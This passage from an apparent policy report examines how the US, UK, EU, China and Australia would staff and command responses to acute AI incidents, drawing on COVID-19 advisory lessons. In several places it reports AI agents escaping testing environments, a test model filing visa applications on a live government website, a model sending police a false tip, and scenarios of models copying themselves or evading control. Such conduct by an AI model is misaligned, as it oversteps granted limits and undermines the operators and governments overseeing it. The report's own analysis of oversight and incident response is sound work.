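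Citizenship reduces the pool further. The study counts only US citizens, because generally only they can get the security clearances that a classified response often requires. It notes that most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI training were born abroad, and that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, since many people born abroad have become citizens. The study doesn't estimate how many of the developers' safety researchers are not citizens.

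The restriction matters less for operators than for advisers. A foreign engineer at a developer could still revoke a model's access on an unclassified order. But the person who knew the model best might not be allowed to see the intelligence that had alarmed the government, and so could not say whether it matched the model's normal behaviour. Other countries have different requirements. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a job advertisement for the UK institute, asks for at least two years' residence in Britain for its standard clearance.

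Even a cleared expert with the right skills needs access to the system. In one of the study's scenarios, a company's model starts revealing secrets about US spy satellites. The Defense Department first obtains legal orders to shut off access to the model, and the experts then work with the company to examine its logs and the model. Hiring more evaluators would not end the government's dependence on the company at this point. Similarly, according to IFP, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's power grids and other critical systems, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release in 2026.

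### Is Washington building capacity or losing it?

CNAS argued in November 2025 that CAISI should become the government's centre of technical expertise on AI and its lead across agencies for AI risks, with enough money to do both. One reason it gives is that the government cannot count on companies to keep it informed. Their voluntary commitments to share information already face hurdles, and CNAS expects them to weaken as companies have more to lose by being open. It therefore wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and a plan to make information-sharing and testing compulsory if the voluntary system fails. CNAS also argues that preparation would protect the industry, because a badly handled disaster could cause a backlash like the one that hindered nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

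CNAS proposes a narrower role for CAISI than lead agency in an emergency. It places CAISI's leadership under the heading of understanding risks. For incident response, it recommends closer links between agencies, updated response manuals and regular exercises with companies. This seems sensible given CAISI's size. Working 40-hour weeks, 20 people could keep fewer than five on duty around the clock. That might be enough to advise a decision-maker, but hardly enough to also coordinate a national response.

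Support for a stronger CAISI spans the political spectrum. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, also calls for more money for CAISI and for protecting it against political turnover.

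CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

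By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials would report informally to a White House office under a new arrangement. Critics feared that the centre's findings would be influenced by politics or muted to suit the industry. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

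Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, according to Transformer. Transformer also found that CAISI was still testing models and had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

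Both accounts could be right, because CAISI could keep its experts while losing influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, used export controls to block two Anthropic models. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The move might get expert advice to decision-makers sooner, but it would take senior people from a very small team and could make their advice less independent.

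### Britain's recruits from developers

Governments can attract some such people, as the UK AI Security Institute has done without matching developers' pay. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, according to an institute job advertisement. The most senior grade in its research scientist advertisement offers £145,000 (about $190,000 at $1.30 to the pound), close to the top of the ordinary US federal scale. More than half of that is a technical allowance on top of a £68,770 salary. The allowance probably helps, but the institute's larger budget and better connections within government may matter as much.

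The AI Security Institute's recruits have produced useful work. The institute tests leading models before release, and Transformer noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had listed several vulnerabilities the institute found in their 2026 models, but none found by CAISI. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security, so officials would at least know whom to call in an emergency.

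People hired from a developer know how it works and no longer depend on it for a salary, though some may still own shares or hope to return. Their knowledge goes out of date as new models replace the ones they worked on. The UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

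Success at testing also does not show how well staff would handle an acute incident. Testers look for weaknesses with the developer's cooperation, but an emergency adviser may have to challenge the developer's account overnight, using incomplete logs. Nobody has measured how well staff at CAISI, the UK institute or the developers do this, so comparisons of their numbers and qualifications are only a rough guide to how they would perform.

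Britain is also getting a £100 million AI biosecurity laboratory backed by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*). The laboratory could add expertise in a field where few people know both AI and biology. But if one of those companies' models helped someone make a pathogen, the government might ask the laboratory for advice about one of the laboratory's own backers.

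## Official plans: who would be in charge

Expert advice helps in an emergency only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it, and few governments have decided who that would be when the danger comes from an AI model. China has added AI to its national emergency plan. The United States, Britain and Australia would mostly adapt arrangements made for other emergencies, and the European Union would rely on a law written mainly to regulate products.

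### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest American body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its name follows an order he signed the week before, telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

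Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and was previously Virginia's solicitor general.
- Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Before that he was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.
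- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former chief business officer of Uber.

None of the four made his career in AI research or emergency management, so they would depend on others for technical advice. Their posts would still be useful. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, Michael can call on the Pentagon's researchers, and Kupor is well placed to speed up the hiring of outside experts. Ferguson's position is more awkward, because if OpenAI or Anthropic told the force about a new incident, they would be telling an official who is already investigating them. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has opened an FTC investigation into both companies and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

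Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, reports that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries will also serve. Riley lists David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI czar until March, as an adviser from outside government, but Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, counts him as a member. The difference could matter because conflict-of-interest rules are generally stricter for people in government posts than for outsiders who give informal advice.

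Riley reports that the task force's charter requires it to plan how the government would respond when AI threatens society, without overregulating the industry or letting companies capture their regulators. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on how the government handles disclosures of security breaches. It will then recommend how agencies could respond better with their existing powers. According to Ruberry, the report should also determine what the federal government is responsible for, so officials evidently consider that unsettled. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so they should end around 12 February 2027.

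At the same meeting, the force commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force discussed no new laws or rules. Michael took on building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). In mid-November he was still working out reporting protocols with the companies, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

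None of this gives the force an operational role in an emergency. Stan points out that it has no statutory authority and no budget. It could not order a cloud provider to suspend an account, and it has no engineers to send. Several of its members have powers in their own departments, and they report to a president who has more, so in practice they might use the force to agree on a response. But they would have to improvise, at least until the plans called for in the charter are written.

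The force also has a purpose that could conflict with firm containment. Trump's announcement says it exists to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Officials who feel that risk strongly might hesitate to withdraw a leading American model, as its developer would, though probably less so because they don't own shares in the developer.

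The most surprising absence from the White House AI task force is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA when Trump launched the force. Four weeks later, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that officials were still leaving it out of public discussions of the force's work. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the force could struggle to deal with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA already works with those companies, and if an incident spread through power grids or hospitals, somebody would have to reach them within hours. CISA still has some part in AI policy, as it co-wrote the voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents that three agencies published in October.

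### Other American arrangements

In July 2026 the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities that advanced models have found. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Trump had told the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office to create it. The group includes developers of open-source models, which users can run on their own machines. It gives officials useful contacts at both the companies that build AI models and the services an incident could disrupt. But its purpose is to get flaws patched before attackers exploit them, which is a different problem from a developer losing control of its own model.

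Trump and the leaders of several AI companies then signed an accord on 29 September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed, according to Stan, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but it is one page long and contains no penalties or timetable. The two refusals matter for emergencies because Microsoft and Amazon run two of the largest cloud businesses. If a model were running on rented computers, the company that could switch them off might not have signed the accord.

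An executive order in June created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The National Security Agency and CAISI test the models. People who had spent a month examining a model would be much better advisers than people seeing it for the first time. However, the framework would not help if something went wrong before the developer handed the model over. The framework is also hard to judge from outside, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

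CAISI reports informally to the White House, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes, so it is unclear whom its staff would advise in an emergency. This could give the Commerce Department, which has the legal power to restrict exports of a model, less direct access to the people who understand the model.

The government used to have a formal group of industry advisers, the AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created in 2024 to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. The board's 22 original members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. The Trump administration disbanded it in January 2025 along with the department's other advisory committees. This was probably a small loss for emergency response, because chief executives can rarely read a model's logs themselves and many of those on the board had a lot of money at stake.

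The nearest thing to a federal manual is a draft update of the national plan for cyber incidents. It has four lines of effort (CISA, 2025): helping victims protect their systems, pursuing whoever is responsible, providing intelligence, and the affected organisation's own response. CISA stresses that the plan is not a step-by-step guide. Much of it would apply to an AI incident, but none of the four lines covers working out why a model behaved as it did. The administration's AI Action Plan asked NIST, working with CAISI and industry, to include AI in such frameworks. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) still presented this work as an outline of the problem.

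The decision would therefore fall to the president or to the head of whichever agency had a suitable power. Export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, work well for stopping a company from supplying a model to foreigners, but they are little help in finding and stopping copies already running.

### Britain

When an emergency in Britain needs several departments, ministers and officials meet in COBR, a long-established committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it, and SAGE, a group of scientists the government assembles for each emergency, can advise it. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so ministers carry out its decisions using their departments' powers.

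Under the lead-department rule, one department takes charge of planning and response for each kind of emergency and the others support it. The rule works well for floods, which are easy to recognise, but several bodies could plausibly lead the response to an AI incident. The science and technology department, which set up the AI Security Institute, knows most about AI. The National Cyber Security Centre would have a strong claim if the model had broken into computer networks, as would the health department if it had helped someone make a pathogen. The 2023 edition of the National Risk Register placed AI among chronic risks, which the government handles through long-term policy, rather than among the acute emergencies for which departments prepare a response.

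COBR could choose a lead department within an hour or so, but in that time it could not establish contacts at cloud providers, develop and test a procedure for withdrawing a model, or compile a list of cleared engineers. Somebody has to maintain these between incidents, and the British arrangements do not name a body responsible for AI response capabilities across departments. Each department might reasonably assume that another had them. The lack of a responsible body seems more serious than the uncertainty over who would take the chair.

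On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Cabinet committees normally settle policy and leave emergencies to COBR, but this one could assign responsibility for the missing capabilities. With the prime minister as chair, it should be able to make departments accept its decision.

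Ministers would also have less power over AI companies than over, say, water companies. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows them to make emergency regulations when existing law is inadequate or too slow, but the government did not use this power even during COVID-19. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most and would have little practical force against servers abroad. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The powers to direct AI companies that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has urged may therefore not come soon.

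### The European Union

The European Union has stronger legal powers over AI models than Britain does, though it designed them for regulation. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model (if necessary with access to its source code), and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

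These powers could be slow to use. A company normally has at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposes a measure. Officials can skip this step when the matter is urgent, so their speed would depend on how readily they invoked the exception and how confident they were that they could defend that decision in court. To be confident, they would need to know what had gone wrong, and much of the evidence for that would come from the developer.

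The powers may also not cover some of the most worrying cases. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue this exemption covers AI agents that escaped from their developers' tests in 2026. The Commission seems to disagree, since Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Until this is settled, an unreleased model running on rented computers in Europe might be outside the AI Office's authority.

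A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. Members must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests. The EU has therefore already found outside experts and checked their conflicts of interest, which most governments would have to do during the emergency. But the members have other jobs, and the Commission chose them for their scientific knowledge. They would see a developer's logs only if the Commission obtained them.

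National governments would make many of the other decisions, because they remain responsible for national security and civil protection. If a model were disrupting hospitals in Spain and Poland, the European Commission could order the developer to withdraw it, but Spanish and Polish authorities would decide whether to disconnect the hospitals. They might also want to act before the Commission did.

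### China

China named AI in its national emergency plan in February 2025. According to *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum opinion piece by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the Australian charity Good Ancestors, the plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. National guidelines also set out a four-phase response and severity levels for AI incidents, which help determine who takes charge. The State Council, China's cabinet, directs the response to the most serious emergencies under the leadership of the Communist Party, and local governments handle smaller ones.

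China's general emergency plan includes an entry on AI incidents. The entry makes officials responsible for such incidents, which is more than most governments have done, but it doesn't specify who can shut down a particular model or how. Grundy and Sadler may therefore be a little generous in calling China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis.

Technical work would probably centre on CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team. It coordinates the response to cyber incidents with network operators and security companies, and runs the hotline that organisations use to report them to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its experience is with networks and malicious software, so it would probably need a developer's engineers to operate a model and explain why it had misbehaved. Chinese officials would have less trouble than Western ones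 getting those engineers to follow orders, but might find it harder to get them to admit a mistake if the engineers expected to be punished.

### Australia

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework gives each listed hazard a lead minister, a coordinating department and usually its own plan, but it does not list AI. The National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within this framework. Grundy and Sadler fear that officials would treat AI incidents as cyber incidents by default, in which case the cyber security minister would lead and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate, using the Australian Cyber Response Plan.

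Grundy and Sadler argue that the cyber incident framework would often be a poor fit for AI incidents. It defines a cyber incident as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these, and a model that escapes its operator's control causes harm through its own behaviour, not because somebody has compromised it. Treating such events as cyber incidents could bring in the wrong people and give them the wrong instructions.

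The argument is only partly convincing. A biological attack already has responders, whether or not AI helped the attacker plan it, and a model that copied itself onto other people's computers would affect the integrity of those systems. Officials have also practised the cyber plan. The better reason for an AI plan is that the cyber plan's contacts do not include the people who would be needed. Grundy and Sadler note that AI developers, data centre operators and AI safety institutes are mostly unfamiliar with Australia's emergency arrangements. They say these groups should have their first contact with the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings government and industry together in a crisis, before a crisis happens.

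They want the government to add AI to the framework and write a dedicated plan. The plan would specify who may authorise measures such as restricting access to a model, returning a service to an earlier version or asking a computing provider to act, and how each measure would affect the essential services that depend on the model. It would also set up lines of communication with other countries, especially the United States, since many of the models and companies involved would be overseas. Officials would then rehearse the plan in national exercises.

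Australia has an unusual power under its critical infrastructure law. A minister can authorise directions to the owner of an essential system. As a last resort in a serious cyber incident, the minister can also have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency, work on the system directly. This comes close to giving the government its own operator. Grundy and Sadler point out that the law does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, and they want the government to make sure the law clearly covers the main providers. Even then, the power would be of little use against a model on servers in another country.

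### Who hears first

All these arrangements start when somebody tells the government, and in most cases that somebody is the developer.

| Rule or proposal | Who hears first | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state Office of Emergency Services, or any suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent risk | When the developer discovers the incident |
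| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer learns that its model was involved |
| The Super Intelligence Force's demand of October 2026 | Federal officials, through a system still in development | Immediately | Not defined |
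| The 2025 proposal for a national security incident regime | A government agency | 24 hours | When an incident occurs or comes to light |

The first official to hear of an incident might therefore work for a state office that usually deals with wildfires, or for a financial regulator. Neither agency could order much on its own. California's office may pass a report on to the governor or the federal government, but the law does not require it to. In China, rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical networks one hour to report a serious cyber incident, but the rules cover an AI incident only if it is also a cyber incident.

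Reporting deadlines matter less than they seem to, because most of them start to run only on the developer's own judgement. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected only in late September. If a legal deadline had run from detection, the report would have been due about 75 days after the event under a 15-day limit and about 61 days after it under a 24-hour limit. Better detection could have saved far more time than the stricter deadline. But detection also depends on the developer, and one that looks less carefully will find fewer incidents to report.

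A developer also has discretion over how it describes an event and which facts it includes in its first account. If it reports an outage rather than a loss of control, it will probably reach a different official, who will bring in different advisers. A government with no other information may spend its first day testing the developer's explanation and never think of another. This can happen even if the developer is honest. Its engineers will often settle on the most ordinary explanation because it is usually right.

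Fear of liability makes the first account even more guarded because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report could show a plaintiff or prosecutor what the company knew and when. Washington has tried both threats and reassurance. After Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications on a live government website, the force told developers to report and immediately remedy such behaviour. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but without a statute they could not impose a penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold 2026) calls the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

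In mid-November, according to Emergent, the force took the opposite approach and advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This would probably produce more reports, especially if it reassured companies about Ferguson's FTC. It would not protect them from private lawsuits or state prosecutors, so their lawyers would still have reason to edit the first account of an incident. If agencies applied the relief too broadly, a developer could escape the consequences of a serious failure by reporting it promptly.

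A clearer definition of what to report would leave less to the developer's discretion. The October guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA uses the term "control incident" for a case in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also provides channels for sharing near misses. It is much broader than SB 53, most of whose reporting triggers require harm, but it is voluntary. It also excludes cases in which an attacker's instructions were the primary cause. Nobody may know in the first hours whether an attacker was involved, so a developer could wait for a diagnosis before deciding whether to report. It would be better for developers to report an event before they have classified it.

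*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that developers notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours. Before releasing a model, developers would also prepare a "national security case", an argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. After an incident, the agency would also be involved in correcting the developer's security procedures. A day is too short for a developer to produce a full explanation, which is an advantage because the agency would see the evidence before the company had settled on one account of it. The short deadline would also lead to more false alarms, and the agency would need enough specialists to sort through them at any hour, which a team of CAISI's size would struggle to do.

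Even a 24-hour rule works only if the developer notices the incident and is willing to call it one. Governments can rely less on developers by also collecting reports from others. SB 53 lets members of the public report to the Office of Emergency Services and protects certain employees who raise concerns. Cloud providers are a more promising source when a model is running on rented computers, but they would need a way to distinguish a runaway model from a customer's ordinary heavy use.

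### Who would do each job

The table shows who would probably fill each job if an acute AI incident began in December 2026. Governments differ a good deal in who would give the order, but almost everywhere the operators receiving it would work for a developer or a cloud provider.

| Jurisdiction | Decision-maker | Technical adviser | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, or the head of an agency with a suitable power. Gap: no lead agency for AI incidents | CAISI, the National Security Agency and the national laboratories. Gap: no settled emergency role | Developer or cloud provider. Gap: no dedicated federal power to order a shutdown |
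| United Kingdom | The minister who chairs COBR, with a lead department. Gap: no named owner of AI response capabilities across departments | The AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and SAGE | Developer or cloud provider. Gap: few powers to direct them, especially abroad |
| European Union | The Commission for withdrawing a model, and national governments for protecting the public. Gap: no single decision-maker | The AI Office and its scientific panel | Developer or cloud provider. Gap: uncertain authority over unreleased models |
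| China | The State Council, or local governments for smaller incidents | CNCERT. Gap: experience mainly with networks, not model behaviour | Developer or cloud provider, under state direction |
| Australia | The minister for the nearest listed hazard, probably cyber security. Gap: AI is not a listed hazard | Gap: no body with an assigned role in AI emergencies | Developer or cloud provider, often overseas, with the Australian Signals Directorate as a last resort for critical infrastructure |

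## Evidence from pandemics: scientific advisers and industry recruits

In most countries, the person in charge of an acute AI incident would have to find technical help quickly. COVID-19 is probably the best-documented case of governments doing this. Britain and the United States called in scientists to advise on the disease and people from the drug industry to help obtain vaccines. A British public inquiry has since taken evidence under oath about both kinds of help.

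### How SAGE worked

SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, has no permanent members. The fullest account of its work during COVID-19 is in Hallett's (2025) *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, called the first meeting for 22 January 2020. He and Sir Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chose the first experts in consultation with SAGE's secretariat. They wanted people in the most relevant fields, including some who had worked on earlier outbreaks such as Ebola. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to choose scientists who were already "known". By February 2022, SAGE had met 105 times and more than 350 scientists had contributed, most of them unpaid and on top of their usual jobs.

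Advice reached ministers through a narrow channel. Specialist sub-groups on subjects such as modelling and behaviour sent their work to SAGE. After each SAGE meeting, the secretariat wrote minutes setting out a consensus view, and Vallance and Whitty approved them. The two men also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. Officials could observe the meetings and report back to their departments, but SAGE received very little information in return, because Vallance and Whitty did not tell it what ministers were discussing. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but it also meant they had to guess what ministers were considering. A co-chair of the behavioural group said that its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole".

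SAGE could estimate how closing schools would affect infections, but ministers had to decide whether to close them, and they also had to consider children's education and parents' jobs. Vallance's rule was that "science advisers advise and ministers decide". GO-Science (2024), the office that supports the chief scientific adviser, defended this structure as sound and effective in its evidence to the Inquiry. Hallett agreed that SAGE needed no fundamental change, though she found many problems with how governments used it.

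### What the Inquiry found

SAGE reached consensus quickly for a scientific committee. One of its modellers estimated that doing so delayed advice by at most two days, and Hallett thought the delay was worthwhile. An acute AI incident might be over in two days, so advisers would have to give a provisional view immediately and correct it later.

The scientists were also delayed because they did not know which measures ministers would consider. The modeller John Edmunds said that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The modellers had in effect made a political judgement for ministers. Advisers on an AI incident could do the same if they never mentioned withdrawing a popular AI model because they assumed no minister would agree to it. Hallett suggests that advisers offer a range of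 options and state how confident they are, which SAGE did only occasionally.

The scientists also made mistakes. Vallance told the Inquiry that they had been "wrong" to think that the government could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, the BBC reported. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's overall verdict on Britain's four governments was that they often did "too little, too late" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). The Inquiry found that the delay could have cost more than 20,000 lives, according to Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). That figure is best treated as rough because it rests on modelling, and the head of the statistics regulator wrote to the Inquiry about how its report had presented modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*.

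SAGE drew on medicine, epidemiology, virology and behavioural science, but its modelling group relied heavily on two London institutions. Economics had no equivalent of SAGE. The Treasury thought its own staff were sufficient, yet it never estimated how many jobs and how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In October 2020 Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Governments responding to an AI incident could easily repeat this imbalance, getting plenty of advice about what a model might do next but very little about what would happen to hospitals and banks if it suddenly became unavailable.

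The UK government at first kept SAGE's advice secret, as it had in earlier emergencies. It released some papers in March 2020 but did not publish the minutes until 29 May, more than two months into the first lockdown. By then a former chief scientific adviser had set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public. Publication later became routine, and the government had released 684 papers and minutes by April 2021, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Hallett wants governments to publish technical advice as early as possible, with exceptions for matters such as national security and commercial confidentiality. In an AI incident those exceptions might cover most of the useful evidence, since a description of how a model evaded its controls could help somebody repeat the evasion.

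Ministers often struggled to understand the scientific advice they received. Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled", and ministers repeatedly mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. In public they said they were "following the science", using some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that this obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions and may have contributed to the abuse scientists suffered. Whitty needed police protection for nine months. A minister who claimed to be following an AI developer's advice would obscure responsibility in the same way, and the developer would also have a financial interest in the decision.

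Smaller governments had the further problem of relying on one or two people. The scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020, and nobody set up a local equivalent of SAGE until he returned. Governments in most countries similarly have few AI experts. Hallett recommends a register of willing experts, updated through open calls, with standard terms covering pay and personal security. A register would cost little and would be at least as useful for AI as for pandemics.

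### The White House Coronavirus Task Force

The White House Coronavirus Task Force combined scientific advice and policymaking, which SAGE kept apart. Vice President Mike Pence led it from late February 2020. Its members included cabinet secretaries and government scientists such as Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, and Deborah Birx, who coordinated the response. They discussed policy together, then announced it at televised briefings, which were held almost daily that spring and often included President Trump.

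The advantage of this arrangement over the British one was that Fauci and Birx could explain the evidence to the president directly and learn at once which measures he would consider. But scientists who stand beside a president while he announces a policy appear to endorse it, and if they disagree they must either contradict him in public or keep quiet. In April 2020 Trump wondered aloud at a briefing whether injecting disinfectant might treat the disease, while Birx sat nearby and did not correct him. Trump could also change the advice he received by choosing new advisers. In August he brought in Scott Atlas, a radiologist who opposed broad restrictions, and Fauci and Birx lost influence.

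The two countries differed only in degree. Vallance and Whitty also appeared beside ministers at press conferences, and Dame Angela McLean, Vallance's successor, told the Inquiry that this reinforced the impression that science alone determined policy. Much of the American evidence comes from memoirs and partisan congressional investigations, so it is hard to separate the effects of the task force's design from those of the president's views. The Super Intelligence Force resembles the coronavirus task force more than it resembles SAGE, except that none of its four leaders is a specialist in the subject.

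### Kate Bingham and the Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's business department set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 to bring government, universities and industry together in the search for a vaccine, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Bingham (2025) recalls in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that the civil servants who first staffed it had little pharmaceutical expertise and no close relationships with vaccine companies. Vallance, who had proposed the taskforce, understood the industry because he had run research at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. The government had his expertise largely by luck. One submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) pointed out that developing and buying vaccines was not part of his job, and that the government could not count on his successors having the same background.

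Johnson appointed Kate Bingham to chair the taskforce in May 2020. She had studied biochemistry and was a managing partner at SV Health Investors, a life sciences venture capital firm. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that she brought in outside experts because Whitehall lacked the necessary skills. Her deputy, Clive Dix, had led biotechnology companies. He told the inquiry that a team with industry experience vetted the candidate vaccines. He had known Bingham for more than 15 years, and she had backed him to run two companies. The taskforce, like SAGE, recruited quickly because its leaders called people they knew.

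Some of Bingham's financial interests were close to her public work. Pharmafile's *Head of UK’s COVID-19 vaccine taskforce faces questions over biotech fund* (2020) reported that her firm, SV, had stakes in Alchemab and Adimab, two companies involved in developing antibody treatments. She had denied that SV backed any business connected with COVID-19 vaccines, which could still be true, since antibody treatments are not vaccines. Pharmafile's *Head of UK vaccine taskforce grilled over government investment* (2020) reported that a fund run by SV was due to receive £49 million of government money. Her husband was also a Treasury minister.

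The government had some safeguards. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that officials checked her interests before her appointment, and that ministers and officials made the spending decisions. The department said that she had resigned from Alchemab and stepped away from her role at SV before she started, though she remained a partner there. According to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, officials agreed steps to manage every member's conflicts of interest, and the department's senior management approved them.

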